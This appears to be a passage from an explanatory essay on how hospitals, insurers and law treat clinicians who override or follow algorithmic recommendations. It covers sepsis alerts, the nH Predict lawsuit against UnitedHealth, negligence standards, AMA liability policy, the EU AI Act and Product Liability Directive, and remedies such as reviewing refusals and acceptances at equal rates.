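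Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert she was sure was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol directed, although the test could expose him to infection and add to his bill.

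The hospital described its rules differently, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. It said that protocols such as taking blood after an alert are recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". Beebe described the threat of discipline and did not say that the hospital had punished her.

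If staff expect a penalty for overriding a recommendation, they will act on that expectation whatever the written policy is. People Managing People describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and nobody had told them when a change was warranted. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because each one attracted attention from their superiors, while following the algorithm did not.

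It can still be reasonable for a sepsis protocol to make refusing harder than complying. If missing a case of sepsis were 20 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, a nurse acting for the patient should skip the test only when she is more than 95% sure that the alert is wrong. Some evidence suggests that delay matters. *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, from the American Medical Association, describes a study of a system called TREWS. Patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when staff dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but staff may still have confirmed the most obvious cases fastest.

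The balance is different for treatments that can do serious harm. The AI Incident Database (2026) records a nurse's account of a sepsis alert for a dialysis patient at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The nurse objected that fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a physician ordered another treatment. A hospital that penalises nurses equally for delaying fluids and delaying a blood test ignores this difference. It would do better to set a separate threshold for each step of the protocol.

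### Staff held close to an algorithm

The best-known dispute about pressure to follow a recommendation concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, is a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group and manages this care for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare.

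In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and disciplined and dismissed those who departed from its projections. They took these claims largely from reporting by the health news site STAT. According to the AI Incident Database, documents STAT obtained show that the target was 3% in 2022 and 1% in 2023. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours.

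UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a planning aid. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve a longer stay but may not deny one. If they are unsure, they refer the case to a physician. Only physicians deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the algorithm. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company also said it was false that naviHealth encourages employees to use a tool to deny care.

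Both accounts could be partly true. A coordinator who can only approve or refer is formally free to depart from the projection. But if the target exists, each long stay she approves counts against her, while a stay that ends too early is recorded under a physician's name. She would then have a high R and a very low C.

C is lower when fewer patients object. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that patients appealed about 12% of the requests for care that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023. Even with equal penalties, the threshold would be 89% if managers noticed every unduly long stay but learned of wrongful denials only through appeals. The complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at 0.2%, which would raise the threshold to 99.8%, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace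 plans, not Medicare Advantage.

The complaint's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so it is weak evidence of the error rate across all denials. Suppose patients appeal 120 of 1,000 denials and reviewers reverse 96 of them. If every reversal means the denial was wrong, and nothing is known about the 880 that weren't appealed, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

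No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith. The main question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone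 affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Negligence and professional guidance

A doctor who refuses correct advice and a doctor who follows bad advice face the same negligence test. In England, under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. American courts generally ask what a reasonable doctor in the same field would have done, though the details vary by state.

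The doctor's own reasons matter less under this test than they would in a moral judgement. If many respected specialists still prescribe drug B, a doctor who prescribed it out of habit can rely on their practice. Once nearly all of them have moved to drug A, prescribing drug B out of habit may be negligent.

A court can also find that a whole profession has been too slow to adopt new equipment. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though carrying radios was not yet general practice. Courts usually defer more to custom in medicine than in shipping, but a patient's family could cite the case to argue that ignoring a very reliable system is careless even if most doctors do it.

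In practice, health care providers are liable in most American states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Contracts can reinforce this. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A clause like that could also protect a developer whose software made a correct recommendation but gave the doctor no reason to believe it.

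American doctors also answer to the state medical boards that license them. In guidance adopted in 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards advises doctors who depart from an AI system's recommended treatment to document their reasons and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly. Doctors who follow a recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care, but the guidance doesn't ask them to write it down. If a patient dies, a doctor who followed bad advice can therefore work out her rationale afterwards. Investigators can criticise a doctor who refused good advice for what her note says or, worse for her, for not having written one.

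### What American physicians want changed

Liability matters to more doctors as AI spreads. In the American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 81% of physicians said they use AI at work, and clear liability rules ranked first among the regulatory actions they thought essential.

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability when doctors refuse AI advice. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws protecting physicians from liability for rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool. The association wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that it wants hospitals, insurers and other organisations to be responsible if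 they require doctors to use a product that causes harmful errors. The policy commits the association to lobbying and does not change the law.

If legislators protected every refusal, the family in the example could be left with nobody to sue. The doctor who gave drug B out of habit would be immune, and the developer would not be liable because its product recommended the safer drug. Under the threshold formula, if R fell to zero while C did not, a self-protecting doctor would also refuse at the slightest doubt. The association also wants to protect doctors who use a tool as intended, which would lower C, but lowering both would leave patients with fewer claims against doctors who carelessly followed or refused a recommendation.

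The association's own framework for AI agents, published in October 2026, supports a narrower protection. It assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). A doctor who understood both risks, had ten minutes to decide and could have given drug A had all four, so by that standard she should be held accountable for an unreasonable refusal.

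### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. Neither article forbids employers from disciplining someone for refusing a recommendation, or determines who pays if the refusal was a mistake.

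These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products, such as many medical devices.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. It covers products that reach the market or come into use after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. If the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or that it caused the injury, a court can presume either or both, as long as they are likely.

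The directive mainly helps patients whose doctors followed bad advice. If the system correctly recommended drug A, its advice was not defective. But a court must also consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions. A family could argue that a screen showing "drug A" without the two risks was unsafe because doctors would predictably ignore the recommendation. If the court agreed, the doctor's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the family. Unlike the developer in Alabama, the manufacturer also could not rely on its licence to avoid paying.

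| Rule | Refusing correct advice | Following bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Liable if below the professional standard and the refusal caused the harm | Same test |
| State medical boards' guidance | Record the reasons and be ready to defend them | Be ready to give a rationale |
| American Medical Association policy (not law) | Would protect the doctor | Would make vendors liable for defects, and organisations liable for tools they require |
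| AI Act, Article 14 (from 2027 and 2028) | Guarantees the power to refuse but does not say who pays | Requires design that guards against over-reliance |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer liable only if something else, such as the display, was defective | Manufacturer liable if the advice was defective |

Each country's own law still governs claims against a careless doctor or hospital. The European Commission proposed common rules on fault and AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

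### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for the same short record whether the doctor accepts or refuses a recommendation, such as "no earlier reaction" or "reaction in 2019". But the penalties will still be unequal if managers read only the refusals, or if they review equal numbers of refusals and acceptances. Suppose doctors refuse 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and a committee reviews all 50 refusals and 50 of the 950 acceptances. It will examine every wrong refusal but only about one in 19 wrong acceptances, so a doctor trying to avoid blame will refuse only when she is more than 95% sure the recommendation is wrong. The committee has to review the same share of refusals and acceptances. Reviewing one in five would mean 10 refusals and 190 acceptances, which takes more work but also reveals where doctors accept bad advice.

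Publishing error rates changes p rather than the penalties. A doctor who believes the system is right 99% of the time needs evidence favoring refusal by more than 99 to 1 before refusing. If she learns that the true figure is 90%, she needs only 9 to 1. Scientific American reports that after hospitals across the United States had adopted a sepsis algorithm from the software company Epic, evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing suggested. (Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that it has since released a second version that performs better.) The American Medical Association wants developers to disclose performance data, and TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the association also supports audits every year and after significant changes to a model. Error rates might also help a doctor in court, since mock jurors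 who learned them were more lenient. They would do little for an employee whose manager punishes every departure from the system, however often the system is wrong.

Such an employee needs protection for reasoned refusals. A law could protect a doctor if she recorded a specific reason at the time, made whatever checks she could, and had evidence the system plausibly lacked. It would cover the doctor who learned of the earlier reaction and exclude the one who acted out of habit. It would have to bind employers as well as courts, because Beebe feared discipline, not a lawsuit. The European Data Protection Supervisor holds that people have real authority over a system only if they can use that authority without fearing consequences from their own organisation. Staff may learn to paste in a stock phrase, so a reason such as "clinical judgement" should not be enough. If the law protects the doctor,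 the patient's family would need compensation from someone else.

If a hospital had to compensate patients when its doctors wrongfully refused or wrongfully accepted automated recommendations, it would lose money by pushing them towards either error. It would also have a reason to fix the screen, the time limit and the alerts, which doctors cannot fix themselves. The hospital could still discipline a doctor who understood the risks and refused a recommended drug because she disliked taking advice from a computer.

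This works less well when the institution profits from the mistake. Suppose an insurer saves $10,000 each time it wrongly ends a patient's care early, and only 12% of those patients challenge the decision. Even if every challenge succeeds, the insurer still profits unless each one costs it more than about $83,000. Legislators would therefore have to set damages well above the value of the lost care, or require the insurer to have outsiders review a random sample of unchallenged decisions.
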